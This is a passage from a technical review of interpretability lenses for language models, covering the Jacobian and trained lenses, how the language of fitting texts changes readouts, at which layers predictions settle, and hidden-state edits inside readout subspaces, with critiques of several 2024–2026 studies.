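Trained lenses don't always predict the model's final answer, though. Belrose and colleagues gave models a sentence-comparison task with incorrect examples in the prompt. In three models, the lens was most accurate at an early layer, and its accuracy fell to chance by the final layer. A lens that always predicted the model's final answer would have shown the mistakes at every layer, so this one decoded information in the earlier states that later layers overrode.

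### What the Jacobian lens measures

The Jacobian lens has no target distribution. For each layer, it uses

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

The derivative describes how a small change to the state at position *t* and layer $\ell$ changes the final state at the same or a later position *t′*. The average is over positions and ordinary texts. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity.

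In the heart example, moving the state along the direction for "heart" makes the model more likely to mention hearts in most texts, but rarely makes it more likely to write "four". The averaged derivative should therefore show "heart". This makes the Jacobian lens useful for finding intermediate steps but less suited to tracking which candidates for the next token the model favors. Barez and colleagues likewise distinguish the logit lens and the trained lens, which estimate the next token, from the Jacobian lens, which describes how a state influences the model's outputs.

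Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured how well the lens follows the next token in Qwen3-8B. They counted the consecutive layers, going back from the end, where the lens's top token matched the actual next token of the text. The average over six tasks was 0.94 layers. It rose to 1.00 when they used only same-position derivatives and fell to 0.63 without them. Same-position derivatives are the natural choice for a next-token subspace, but the improvement is small.

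Yan and colleagues also explain mathematically what the lens approximates. If hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, and the average of the current and later final states is a function $f$ of one hidden state, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right]=\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right side is the ordinary least-squares regression slope. On this account, the Jacobian lens is close to the best linear predictor of the model's current and future final states, without being fitted to them.

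Even for Gaussian states, the derivative and the regression can disagree because the final states also depend on the hidden states at other positions. Suppose the output is $h+c$, where $c$ comes from an earlier position, has the same variance as $h$, and has a correlation of 0.5 with it. The derivative with respect to $h$ is 1, but the regression slope is 1.5 because $h$ also predicts $c$.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object to the Gaussian assumption because a few values in the hidden states are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues do include an error term for this departure from a Gaussian distribution, and another for the network's curvature. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were largest in early layers and shrank towards the output, which may explain why the lens fails in early layers. Barez and colleagues place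 the most informative layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38 to 92 percent of the depth.

An averaged derivative can be zero even for a coordinate that affects the prediction. In an invented example, a coordinate is 0 in half of all texts and 10 in the other half, and a later layer adds 1 to the score of "Rome" when the coordinate is above 5. A small change from either value has no effect, so the average derivative is zero and the Jacobian lens misses the coordinate. A regression slope of 0.1 would predict the coordinate's effect exactly.

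Effects can also cancel. Ostrow and colleagues show that the strength with which the lens registers a direction $v$ of length one is a product:

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the effect on later states. The factors $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$ lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later positions and across contexts, respectively. If a direction favours "Rome" in 60 percent of contexts and has the opposite effect in the rest, averaging over contexts leaves only a fifth of its strength. Such a direction may still be what distinguishes two candidates in a particular prompt. None of the factors depends on how much the hidden states vary along the direction, so we cannot infer the projection share from a strong signal in the lens.

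Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey that partly addresses cancellation. It sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each cluster, and combines the averages using fitted weights. The weights are fitted to make intermediate steps visible on labelled tasks such as the heart question, so the J++-lens is less independent of a target than the original lens.

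An informal replication on GPT-2 small and medium found no advantage for the Jacobian lens over the logit lens. It compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own top token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 texts instead of 30 didn't change the result. Leaving out the first positions of each text improved its early-layer ranks by up to a factor of 20, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer tested in the small model.

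One modified version, which kept only the largest 1 percent of the matrix's entries, did win at seven of the 11 layers. It did so by ranking commas, spaces and other common tokens highly, and it produced only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts. Anyone comparing lenses by rank should therefore look at the tokens too.

These results probably don't extend to larger models. The larger of the two models tested has only 355 million parameters, and the logit lens already works reasonably well on GPT-2, as Belrose and colleagues noted, so there is less to correct. The results do show that multiplying by the averaged derivative can make a next-token readout worse.

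### The fitting text can decide the language

Both lenses need a collection of texts, and the choice of texts affects which tokens they show. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English texts and another on Chinese texts, then applied both to identical hidden states. One prompt asked in Chinese for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens ranked "London" first, while the Chinese lens ranked "伦敦" (London) first.

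They repeated the comparison on 80 prompts. In Ministral-3-8B, they also fitted a second set of lenses on different texts in the same language, to see how much the choice of texts alone matters.

| Ministral-3-8B | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese lenses differ in top token | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Two English lenses differ | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
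| Two Chinese lenses differ | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

In Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51 to 80 percent of prompts. English and German lenses also disagreed often, although the two languages share a script. Lenses fitted by ridge regression, which are closely related to the trained lens, disagreed on up to 94 percent. Raising the number of texts per lens from 100 to 300 barely changed the rates.

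A plausible explanation is that the middle layers represent the city, and the later layers convert that into a word based on the text's language. The derivative averaged over English texts therefore maps the city's direction to "London", while the derivative averaged over Chinese texts maps it to "伦敦".

He et al. conclude that the language of the tokens a fitted lens produces doesn't establish which language the model is computing in. This weakens an inference by Gurnee et al., who took English tokens on a Chinese prompt as a sign that the model was working in English. The objection applies less to the finding by Wendler et al. on Llama-2, because they used the logit lens, which isn't fitted to any text. But using the logit lens means assuming that the later layers leave directions unchanged.

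The text used to fit the lens affects both which candidates are selected for a readout subspace and how they are mapped back to earlier layers. For the capital prompt, a lens fitted on English text might list "London", "Paris" and "England" but not the Chinese word that the model is about to produce. It is safest to fit the lens on texts in the language of the prompts, and to check that a lens fitted on other texts of the same kind ranks the candidates in the same order.

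### Replacing tokens with shared features

He and colleagues' own remedy is to compare lenses by the features behind a token's score. Their method, Sparse Readout Prism, breaks each unembedding direction into parts that many tokens share:

$$w_t=\mu+\sum_i c_{t,i}\,f_i+r_t$$

The vector $\mu$ is the average unembedding direction, the $f_i$ are the shared feature directions, and $r_t$ is the part the features don't reproduce. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild its input from a few active features, finds the features and the coefficients $c_{t,i}$. It uses only the rows of the output matrix and the model's final states on English text, so the features don't depend on the text used to fit a lens.

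With $u$ as the normalised state after a lens has transported it, the margin between two tokens becomes

$$(w_a-w_b)\cdot u=\sum_i (c_{a,i}-c_{b,i})\,(f_i\cdot u)+(r_a-r_b)\cdot u$$

As a toy example, suppose "London" is three parts city feature and one part English feature, and "伦敦" is three parts city feature and one part Chinese feature. If one lens gives a state with 2 along the city feature and 1 along the English feature, "London" scores 7 and "伦敦" scores 6. If another lens puts the 1 along the Chinese feature instead, the scores swap. The city feature contributes 6 to both scores in either case.

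The real lenses often show this pattern. When the English and Chinese lenses produced different tokens, the same feature made the largest contribution to both in 44 percent of cases in Qwen3.5-9B and about 60 percent in Ministral-3-8B. He and colleagues also compared the complete sets of contributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical sets. The similarity between English and Chinese lenses averaged about 0.70, so they share much of their content, but far from all of it. It averaged 0.98 to 0.99 between lenses in the same language on Ministral, and less than 0.10 between different concepts.

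The decomposition is approximate. Without the leftover term, it predicted the correct leader and came within half of the true margin for 72 to 81 percent of the comparisons, depending on the model. This was 9 to 17 percentage points better than the best simpler method. But when He and colleagues replaced the whole output matrix of Gemma-4-E2B with its reconstruction, the top token stayed the same for only 33 percent of states.

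Shared features could also serve as the axes of a readout subspace, so that "London" and "伦敦" would count as one candidate in tracking which city the model favours. The subspace might not be small, because a single token can use up to 256 features in the main version of the method, and the difference between two tokens can involve twice as many. The features also vary between training runs. In Qwen3.5-2B, a newly trained set recovered 72 to 75 percent of the related tokens that two earlier sets had agreed on, so a curve that follows one feature across layers would need checking against a second set.

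## At which layers does the leading token settle?

The layer at which the leading token settles varies with the text. In multiple-choice questions, the winning letter often takes the lead over one or two layers, at a depth characteristic of the model. In ordinary text, some common words lead from the first few layers, while facts and content words usually take the lead in the second half of the network. The measured layer also depends on the lens and the definition of settling, and these choices explain much of the disagreement between studies.

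### Five dates for one prediction

In an invented example, an eight-layer model continues "The Colosseum is in the city of". The table lists the lens scores of three tokens, and all other tokens score far lower.

| Layer | the | Paris | Rome | Leader | Margin of "Rome" over its best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | the | −4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | the | −3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | the | −1 |
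| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Rome | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | Paris | −1 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.5 | Paris | −0.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Rome | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 8 | Rome | 5 |

"Rome" enters the top two at layer 3 and first leads at layer 4. It then loses the lead to "Paris" and regains it at layer 7, which is the settling layer. The margin grows most at layer 8, by 4 points.

A fifth date comes from Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, who average over the whole curve. They follow a word's surprisal, $s=-\log p$, and take the centre of all its changes:

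$$D=\frac{\sum_i v_i\,|s_i-s_{i-1}|}{\sum_i |s_i-s_{i-1}|}$$

Here $v_i$ is the midpoint of the step from layer *i* − 1 to layer *i*. *D* is the resolution depth, expressed as a fraction of the network's depth. In the example, the centre lies at 3.8 layers, because the surprisal of "Rome" falls most between layers 2 and 3, where its probability rises from 4 to 24 percent.

The settling layer is sensitive to small changes in the scores. If "Paris" had scored 3.9 instead of 5 at layers 5 and 6, "Rome" would have settled at layer 4 instead of layer 7. The resolution depth changes more smoothly, but it can't show that "Paris" was ever ahead.

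*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) divides the settling layer by the index of the last layer so that models of different depth can be compared. The paper also notes that the model is sure to write the settled token only under greedy decoding, which always picks the top token. If tokens are sampled instead, the settling layer may be that of a token that never appears in the text.

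The leading token can appear to settle several layers earlier or later depending on the lens. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) lists the top token after every fourth layer of OLMo3-7B at one position. The model's eventual choice is the top token from layer 16 on with the paper's own readout, from layer 20 with the Jacobian lens, and from layer 24 with the logit lens. Models also differ under the same lens. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) used the logit lens and found that the probabilities of likely next words changed sharply at the last layer of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but rose gradually in Pythia-160M. The sharp change may be partly due to the logit lens reading the earlier layers badly.

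Even with one model and one lens, the correct token can become the top prediction at one layer and lose that position at a later one. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applies a trained lens to a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens and reports the share of tokens that first become the top prediction at each layer. These shares add up to about 44 percent by the second-to-last layer, but the lens's accuracy at that layer is only 37 percent. So about one in seven of the tokens that had ranked first no longer did.

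### Do the top tokens settle in order of rank?

Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, asked what a model does after its leading token has settled. They defined the settling layer for each rank as the layer after which the token at that rank no longer changes. They applied the logit lens to 60,000 tokens of news text in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, and kept only those for which the leading token had settled within the first 85 percent of the layers.

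On average, the top-ranked token settled first, then the second, and so on through the fifth (p < 0.001 for each step). The order was similar in an image classifier and, for the top three tokens, in a speech-recognition model. Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works through a series of tasks, each of which determines one place in the ranking. As evidence, they trained a linear classifier to identify from a hidden state which of five tasks the model had reached. It was right 91 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

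In a GPT2-XL with random weights, the top four tokens also settled in order, though less consistently. The classifier worked on this model too, with 86 percent accuracy against 33 percent for guessing. The order therefore doesn't require training, and Lioubashevski and colleagues attribute it to the architecture.

First place may settle before second even without any tasks, because the way rankings work already favours that order. When the first two tokens swap places, second place changes too, so it can rarely settle before first. That would require the old leader to fall below the runner-up and the new leader to rise from below it within a single layer.

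Lower places are also easier to disturb because their scores lie closer together. Among 50,257 random scores from a normal distribution, the expected gap is about 0.2 standard deviations between first and second but only about 0.05 between fourth and fifth. The 85 percent filter also makes lower places appear to settle later than the leader, because it requires only the leader to settle early. The study's statistical test counts ties as disagreements, which makes it stricter. But it compares the real settling layers with randomly shuffled ones, and shuffling removes the dependence between neighbouring places. A better comparison would be with rankings from random sums of updates, like those in the section on artefacts.

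Lioubashevski and colleagues also tried to make a prediction settle early. They chose 200 pairs of positions where GPT2-XL predicted the same word but settled on it at very different layers. In one pair, "artist" settled at layer 25 after the word "wanted" and at layer 40 after the word "the". They fed the layer-25 state at "wanted" into layer 26 at "the". Across the pairs, the prediction usually settled at the layer where they inserted the state if that state came from the settling layer or later, but almost never if it came from an earlier layer.

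They compare the settling layer to a switch that stays on. But the inserted state replaces everything the model had computed at that position, so the remaining layers continue roughly as they did in the original run. In that run, "artist" kept its lead from layer 25 on, by definition, and had not yet secured it at layer 24. We would therefore expect the same sharp difference between these layers even without a switch.

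### Early guesses in ordinary text

The top token at an early layer usually differs from the model's final prediction, and with a trained lens it is usually a very common word. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, cut Wikipedia passages at random points and followed the next-token prediction through four models with the lenses that Belrose and colleagues released. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75 percent of the time, though those tokens make up only about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80 percent of these common-token guesses and nearly all the guesses that were rarer words.

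Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model starts with statistical guesses and refines them as it processes the context. With the logit lens, they found the opposite pattern, in which tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominated the early layers. The models and texts were the same, so the difference comes from the lens. Nearly the whole vocabulary lies outside the top thousand, so a lens that can't decode early states will mostly return tokens from outside it.

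It's less clear that the trained lens shows a prediction the model itself has made, because the lens's constant vector can favour common words whatever the prompt. Gupta and colleagues argue that such a bias would appear at every layer, but a lens needs to favour common words only at layers where the state contains too little other information.

Their retraining test is better evidence. Even after they reduced the weight of "the" in the lens's training by a factor of 1,000, it was still the second most common top prediction in early layers. The early states also seem to contain some information about the next word. "The" makes up 4 to 5 percent of the text, so a lens that always guessed it would probably be overturned more than 80 percent of the time.

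The average layer at which the final token first took the lead varied widely between kinds of token. These are the approximate values for Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers:

| Token the model finally predicts | First layer in the lead |
|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | close to 20 |
| Answer to a factual question, one token long | 15 |
| Three-token answer, first token | 27 |
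| Three-token answer, second token | 20 |
| Three-token answer, third token | 12 |

Determiners appear to settle early partly because of the lens's early predictions. If a lens ranks "the" first whenever a layer gives little information about the next token, it will be correct from an early layer every time the next token is "the". Gupta and colleagues also measured the last layer at which a token entered the top ranks and found similar differences between kinds of word. This doesn't remove the problem, because an early prediction of "the" can stay in the top ranks until a later layer favors another token.

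The pattern within multi-token answers is more convincing. "City" is easy to predict after "New York", so it makes sense that it needs fewer layers than "New". However, the table covers only correct answers. When the models answered incorrectly, the first token of a longer answer no longer needed more layers on average than a one-token answer.

### The hard decision layer

Multiple-choice questions are easier to follow because the candidates are known in advance. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied the logit lens to four instruction-tuned models on four question sets, with 100 questions from each. At every layer they ranked the letters A to D and averaged the rank of the letter that the model finally chose. They define the hard decision layer as the one where this average improves most. (The printed formula has the sign reversed and would select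 the layer where it worsens most.)

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, they obtained these results:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Mean rank of the final choice, one layer earlier and at this layer | Accuracy before, after and at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 2.42, 1.01 | 26%, 87%, 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 2.54, 1.52 | 24%, 63%, 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 2.45, 1.73 | 30%, 56%, 72% |
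| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 1.97, 1.36 | 45%, 68%, 76% |

The layer was the same on all four question sets for Qwen and Mistral. Llama's moved from 18 to 23 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and Granite's from 32 to 33. Changing the number of options from four to three or five made no difference in the two models where this was tested. Replacing the letters with Roman numerals did not move the layer but made the change less sharp.

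"Hard decision" is a fair description for Qwen. For the other models the term overstates the result, because any curve that improves has a layer where it improves most. A mean rank of 1.73 on a scale from 1 to 4 means that a different letter was ahead in at least 24 percent of the questions. For Llama on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, the mean rank at the hard decision layer was still 1.97, which means a different letter was ahead in at least 32 percent.

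The later layers also improved Llama's accuracy by 14 to 17 percentage points on three of the four question sets. These gains are hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that removing up to 44 percent of Llama's layers could keep accuracy competitive.

Gupta and colleagues describe a more gradual process. In Pythia-6.9B, the valid answers rose to the top of the ranking over the whole vocabulary in the first half of the network, and the model chose between them in the second half. On exam questions, the leading letter kept changing. On questions about whether a text was positive or negative, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

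A test of the two phases replaced the hidden state in an exam question with the state from a sentiment question at the same layer. After replacements at early layers, the model still answered with a letter, but after replacements at late layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, this change occurred at about the layer where the lens first ranked all the valid answers at the top. The layers did not match in Llama3-8B because the lens gave a high rank to "neutral", which was not an option.

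Part of the disagreement with the hard decision layer comes from the definition. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal rank only the four letters against one another, so their measure can't show the letters rising in rank relative to the rest of the vocabulary. The lenses and models also differ. Pythia-6.9B is an older model without instruction training, and many exam questions are probably too hard for it. If so, there may be no firm choice for a lens to detect.

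### Do individual answers settle?

An average rank can improve sharply while many individual answers keep changing. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) tracked individual answers by giving three instruction-tuned models the same 3,000 questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, for a total of 9,000 trajectories. At each layer, Rana subtracted the score of the highest-scoring wrong letter from that of the correct one. This margin is positive when the correct answer leads, and its absolute value shows how close the lead is to switching. The margin's change per layer, called the drift, shows whether it is moving toward the correct answer or away from it.

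Rana counted a trajectory as stable if it moved little enough over the last part of the network. Only 31 percent did. The largest group, 42 percent, ended with the correct answer but was still moving late. From the counts for each model we can work out how often stable and unstable answers were correct:

| Model | Stable trajectories | Correct among stable | Correct among unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
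| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 45% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 70% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 18% | 62% | 53% |

Across all three models, 61 percent of the answers in each group were correct, so settling at an early layer does not generally indicate a correct answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the stable answers were wrong more often than right.

Both this study and the one on the hard decision layer use Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and read letter scores at intermediate layers, so neither the model nor the lens explains much of the difference. The question sets differ, but the definition of settling probably matters more. A letter that takes the lead at layer 18 and keeps it improves the average rank, yet Rana can still class the trajectory as unstable if the margin keeps changing. Rana also acknowledges that the cut-off for stability is a convention, and more answers would count as stable under a looser one.

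The margin depends on the content of the question. Deleting text that supported the correct answer lowered it by 2.9 on average, and deleting text that supported a wrong answer raised it by 2.2.

### From four letters to open text

A hard decision layer may exist because every multiple-choice question ends in the same task. The prompt that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal show ends with an opening bracket, after which the model only has to write a letter. The model may choose the content of the answer earlier, in directions that the logit lens doesn't read, and then convert it into a letter at a fixed depth. Rana cites a study with a similar conclusion, that models choose an option by its content before they connect it to its letter.

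Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal looked for the same layer in open text by having Qwen3-4B solve math word problems and applying the lens at the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th tokens of its solutions. The top token settled at around layer 25 on average, as in the multiple-choice questions, but the other tokens showed no clear pattern. They already knew which layer to look for, and they describe the test as preliminary.

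The figures from *Darkness Visible* make it unlikely that the leading token settles at the same layer throughout ordinary text. About 6 percent of tokens first became the top prediction at the first of the 12 layers, a little over 1 percent at each of the next four, and between 3 and 6 percent at each of the following six. "Lincoln" after "Abraham" led from the first layer, while the answer "second" in a prompt about the speed of light took the lead only at the last layer.

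Short factual answers settle somewhere in between. Rana also had four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters answer questions in their own words, where the answer was one of 62 countries, cities, languages or sports. Rana averaged the hidden states of questions with the same answer, instead of using token directions, and checked whether a new question's state was closest to the right average. The hidden states carried only a weak trace of the answer for the first half to two thirds of the network, and then the answer became readable within a single layer.

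The jump was much smaller for sports, the only kind of answer in the test that isn't a name. This method also measures whether the answer can be decoded, so the layer it finds could be well before the one where the answer's token leads in a logit lens. A shared decision layer seems most likely when all the prompts call for the same kind of answer at the same position.

### Late words take longer to read

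Riccio and Maturo tested whether the depth at which a model resolves a word is related to how long people take to read it. People read surprising words more slowly, so the test had to compare words with equal surprisal in the model's final output. They used eight collections of English reading times with 81,957 words in total, and ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with trained lenses. Their controls included each word's length, frequency and final surprisal, the model's uncertainty, and the surprisal at the single layer that best predicted reading times.

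Words with greater resolution depth took longer to read, and so did the words after them. Adding resolution depth improved the prediction of unseen reading times by 0.00026 nats per word (p = 0.001), about 2 percent of the improvement from final surprisal. For GPT-2 on the collection with the clearest effect, an increase of one standard deviation in depth went with a 0.6 to 1.3 percent longer reading time for the word itself.

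Shuffling the order of the layers removed the effect. But the benefit varied a lot between collections, and its average was not significant when the collections were treated as a sample of all possible collections (p = 0.37). The GPT-2 and Pythia results each depended on a single collection.

Neither the settling layer nor the layer with the largest single drop in surprisal improved the predictions. Both measures discard most of the curve, so a study that finds no effect of settling depth may be using too coarse a measure.

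Riccio and Maturo also found that function words, such as "and" or "to", were slightly more common among late-resolving words than early-resolving ones (55 versus 50 percent), whereas Gupta and colleagues found that function words settle early. Both studies used GPT2-XL and Pythia-6.9B with the same released lenses, so the difference must come from which words they compared. Gupta and colleagues compared all the words a model predicts, and function words are easier to predict on average. Riccio and Maturo followed the word that actually came next in the text and compared words with similar final surprisal, which removes this advantage.

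Any flaw in the shared lenses could affect all the results that use them. Riccio and Maturo note that Belrose and colleagues, in a 2025 revision, describe the released lenses as severely undertrained. The effect on reading times disappeared with the logit lens when the readout before the first layer was excluded.

### What a window adds, and what it hides

The settling layer shows when the final leading token took the lead for good, but not which tokens led before it. Collecting the top token at each layer in a window retains those earlier leaders. In the invented example, layers 4 to 8 give "Rome" and "Paris", while the last layer gives only "Rome". The window would therefore provide an axis for comparing the two tokens, and the margin along it would show both changes of leader. In the OLMo3-7B example from *Lexical Reference Frames*, the competing candidates were the titles of two newspapers,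 and intermediate layers contained both.

When GPT2-XL's top token was wrong, the runner-up was more likely to be correct if it had settled early. Lioubashevski and colleagues found that it was correct 32 percent of the time if it had settled into second place at least seven layers before the output, and 17 percent of the time if it took second place only at the last layer.

A merged list does not record when each token led or for how long. It also omits any token that stayed just below the cut-off at every layer, even if that token was a close competitor. A window that starts at a late layer can't show at which layer a token took the lead if the token was already ahead when the window began.

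If a trained lens selected the tokens for a window over the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, the same ten common tokens would make up most of its top predictions. The resulting subspaces would be similar for almost every prompt and would mostly separate words such as "the" and "of". A window that includes early layers should therefore have a larger *k*, so that the selected tokens can also include "Rome" and "Paris".

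## Does changing the hidden state inside the subspace change the prediction?

Changing the hidden state inside a readout subspace always changes the candidates' scores at the last layer, because the output matrix computes those scores from exactly those directions. At earlier layers, the effect depends on whether later layers keep, use or cancel the change. Several experiments have redirected a model's answer by editing only a few dimensions at these layers, but the edit had to be at the right position and within the right range of layers. None of them used a subspace built from the top-ranked tokens of a layer window, so they are only indirect evidence about that method.

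### Three edits

Let $P = UU^\top$ be the projection onto the subspace. The simplest test removes the projection from the hidden state:

$$h' = h - Ph$$

This also removes whatever the projection has in common across all prompts, so the edited state may be unlike any that the model normally produces. Setting the projection to its average over many prompts avoids this problem. A swap instead inserts the projection from another prompt:

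$$h' = h + P(h_{\text{source}} - h)$$

To check that the subspace is special, we can make the same swap in the complement, which is everything outside the subspace:

$$h' = h + (I-P)(h_{\text{source}} - h)$$

Doing both swaps at once replaces the whole state, which is ordinary activation patching. This is also worth running, because an edit inside the subspace is unlikely to change the prediction where replacing the whole state does not.

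The earlier example of a tie that a later layer breaks shows how the results can differ between layers. There, the layer-20 states for the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower differ only in height, which a later layer turns into a lead for "Rome" or "Paris". The readout subspace is the line along (1, −1, 0), the difference between the two token directions. These are the results of swapping parts of the Eiffel Tower state into the Colosseum run, ignoring normalisation:

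| Edit | Final state | "Rome" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| Inside the subspace, last layer | (2, 4, 4) | 8 | 10 |
| Outside the subspace, last layer | (4, 2, −4) | 10 | 8 |
| Inside the subspace, layer 20 | (4, 2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| Outside the subspace, layer 20 | (2, 4, −4) | 8 | 10 |

At the last layer, only the swap inside the subspace changes the answer. At layer 20, only the swap outside it does.

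### Why success at the last layer proves nothing

A swap at the last layer gives the candidates the source prompt's margins by construction. If $w_a - w_b$ lies in the subspace, then

$$(w_a-w_b)\cdot h' = (w_a-w_b)\cdot h_{\text{source}}$$

Normalisation changes the size of this margin but not its sign. If "Paris" scores higher than "Rome" in the source prompt, it also does after the swap, for every pair of prompts and even in a network with random weights. For the same reason, a swap in the complement can't change which of them scores higher, so perfect results on both tests show only that the code works.

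At an earlier layer, the result depends on what the network does next. Suppose we add a vector $\delta$ to the state at the last position. Because layers work by addition, $\delta$ reaches the end together with any changes it causes in the later updates. If those changes add up to $r$, the margin before normalisation changes by

$$(w_a-w_b)\cdot\delta + (w_a-w_b)\cdot r$$

The first term is the direct route, which exists in every network of this design. The second term, the response of the later layers, makes the experiment informative. In the example, the swap outside the subspace at layer 20 has a direct effect of 0 and a response of −4, which turns a lead of 2 for "Rome" into a lead of 2 for "Paris". An edit at an earlier position in the text has no direct route to the next-token logits, because only attention can carry its effect to the last position.

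A large enough edit can still change the prediction by the direct route alone. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) built a browser tool for reading and editing hidden states and tested it on the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-it. In one experiment, they gave the model a country and added a vector to the hidden state at the last position. The vector pointed along the unembedding direction of another country's capital and had the same length as the hidden state. When they made the edit at layer 7 or later, that capital became the top prediction for at least 90 percent of the items.

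Zahedi and colleagues explain that the added vector reaches the output almost unchanged, so this result doesn't mean that the model chooses capitals at layer 7. An edit is more informative if its size comes from the difference between two real states and its effect exceeds the added vector's direct effect on the output.

### A transition about two thirds of the way through

In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) looked for the depth at which a model stops depending on the words of a question and starts depending on the answer it is forming. They gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 144 prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from May is". The models scored the correct month highest among the 12 months on 95, 85 and 70 percent of the prompts.

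The experiments used two kinds of edit, both based on average hidden states rather than token directions. The input edit added the difference between the average states at the words "May" and "June" to the state at "May". The output edit grouped the prompts by the month the model predicted and added the difference between two groups' average states at the last position.

In all three models, input edits had the larger effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and output edits in the last third. Input edits that changed the number of months instead of the starting month gave the same pattern. The measure of the effect, as printed, appears to contain a mistake, because the old answer's score cancels out and only the rise in the new answer's score remains. It would count an edit that raised the scores of all 12 months equally as a success.

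The output edits succeed in late layers partly because of the last-layer effect, since states grouped by predicted month must differ in ways that separate the months' logits by the end. Their failure in early layers is more informative, but it doesn't show that those layers are insensitive to changes at the last position, because the push in Gemma worked from layer 7. Every calendar prompt ends in "is", so the early states at that position probably differ very little, and the difference between two averages is a short vector. The transition therefore seems to mark where the answer arrives at the last position, rather than where the model begins to respond to edits there.

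Haim and McNamee then tested direction and length separately. Pointing the state in the average direction for the new month while keeping its length worked at the last position in the final third of the network. Changing only the length to the new month's average never worked. This failure is guaranteed at the last layer, where a change of length can't alter the ranking of the tokens, but it is informative at earlier layers.

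A similar division appeared in Wikipedia text. For pairs of different tokens, the angle between the two hidden states began to track the difference between the two predictions at about the depth of the transition. The straight-line distance between the states, which also depends on their lengths, had no stable relationship with that difference at any depth.

Changing only the direction failed for the input words at every layer, even the early layers where the unrestricted edit worked, and this is hard to explain. The number of months follows the same opening words in every prompt, so in a decoder-only model the state at "Four" is identical in all 12 prompts that contain it. Turning the state at "Three" to that direction should therefore reproduce the state at "Four" exactly, except for its length. Since these models normalise the input to every layer, a moderate difference in length shouldn't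 matter much. Perhaps the lengths differ more than expected, or the code departs from the description. Either way, the evidence that direction controls the prediction in late layers is stronger than the evidence that it has no such role in earlier ones.

### One word, two positions

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Zahedi and colleagues used 25 such prompts about US cities and 30 about cities in other countries, all of which Gemma answered correctly. With the Jacobian lens, they could read "Texas" both at "Dallas" and, in later layers, at the last position. They wanted to know whether the model used it in both places.

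They tested this with a swap that needs only two words and no second prompt:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot d_o)\,d_o + s\,\lvert h\cdot d_o\rvert\,d_n$$

Here $d_o$ and $d_n$ are the directions of the old and new words, scaled to length one, and $s$ is the strength. With $s = 4$, as used here, the edit adds four times as much of "California" as it removes of "Texas". Some of "Texas" may remain, because the two directions may overlap. If the cosine between them were 0.25, the component along "Texas" would be as large after the edit as before.

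| | US cities | Cities elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| State or country readable at the city, Jacobian lens | from layer 7 | from layer 15 |
| State or country readable at the city, logit lens | from layer 22 | from layer 24 |
| Swap at the city gives the new capital | 92% (layer 21) | 98% (layer 18) |
| Swap at the last position gives the new capital | at most 8% | at most 22% |

At the city's position in the prompt, the swap worked about as often as replacing the whole hidden state with the one from a prompt about another city. Swapping the city's name there worked less often, in 65 percent of US cases and 85 percent of the others, so the model seems to depend more on the US state or country than on the city's name.

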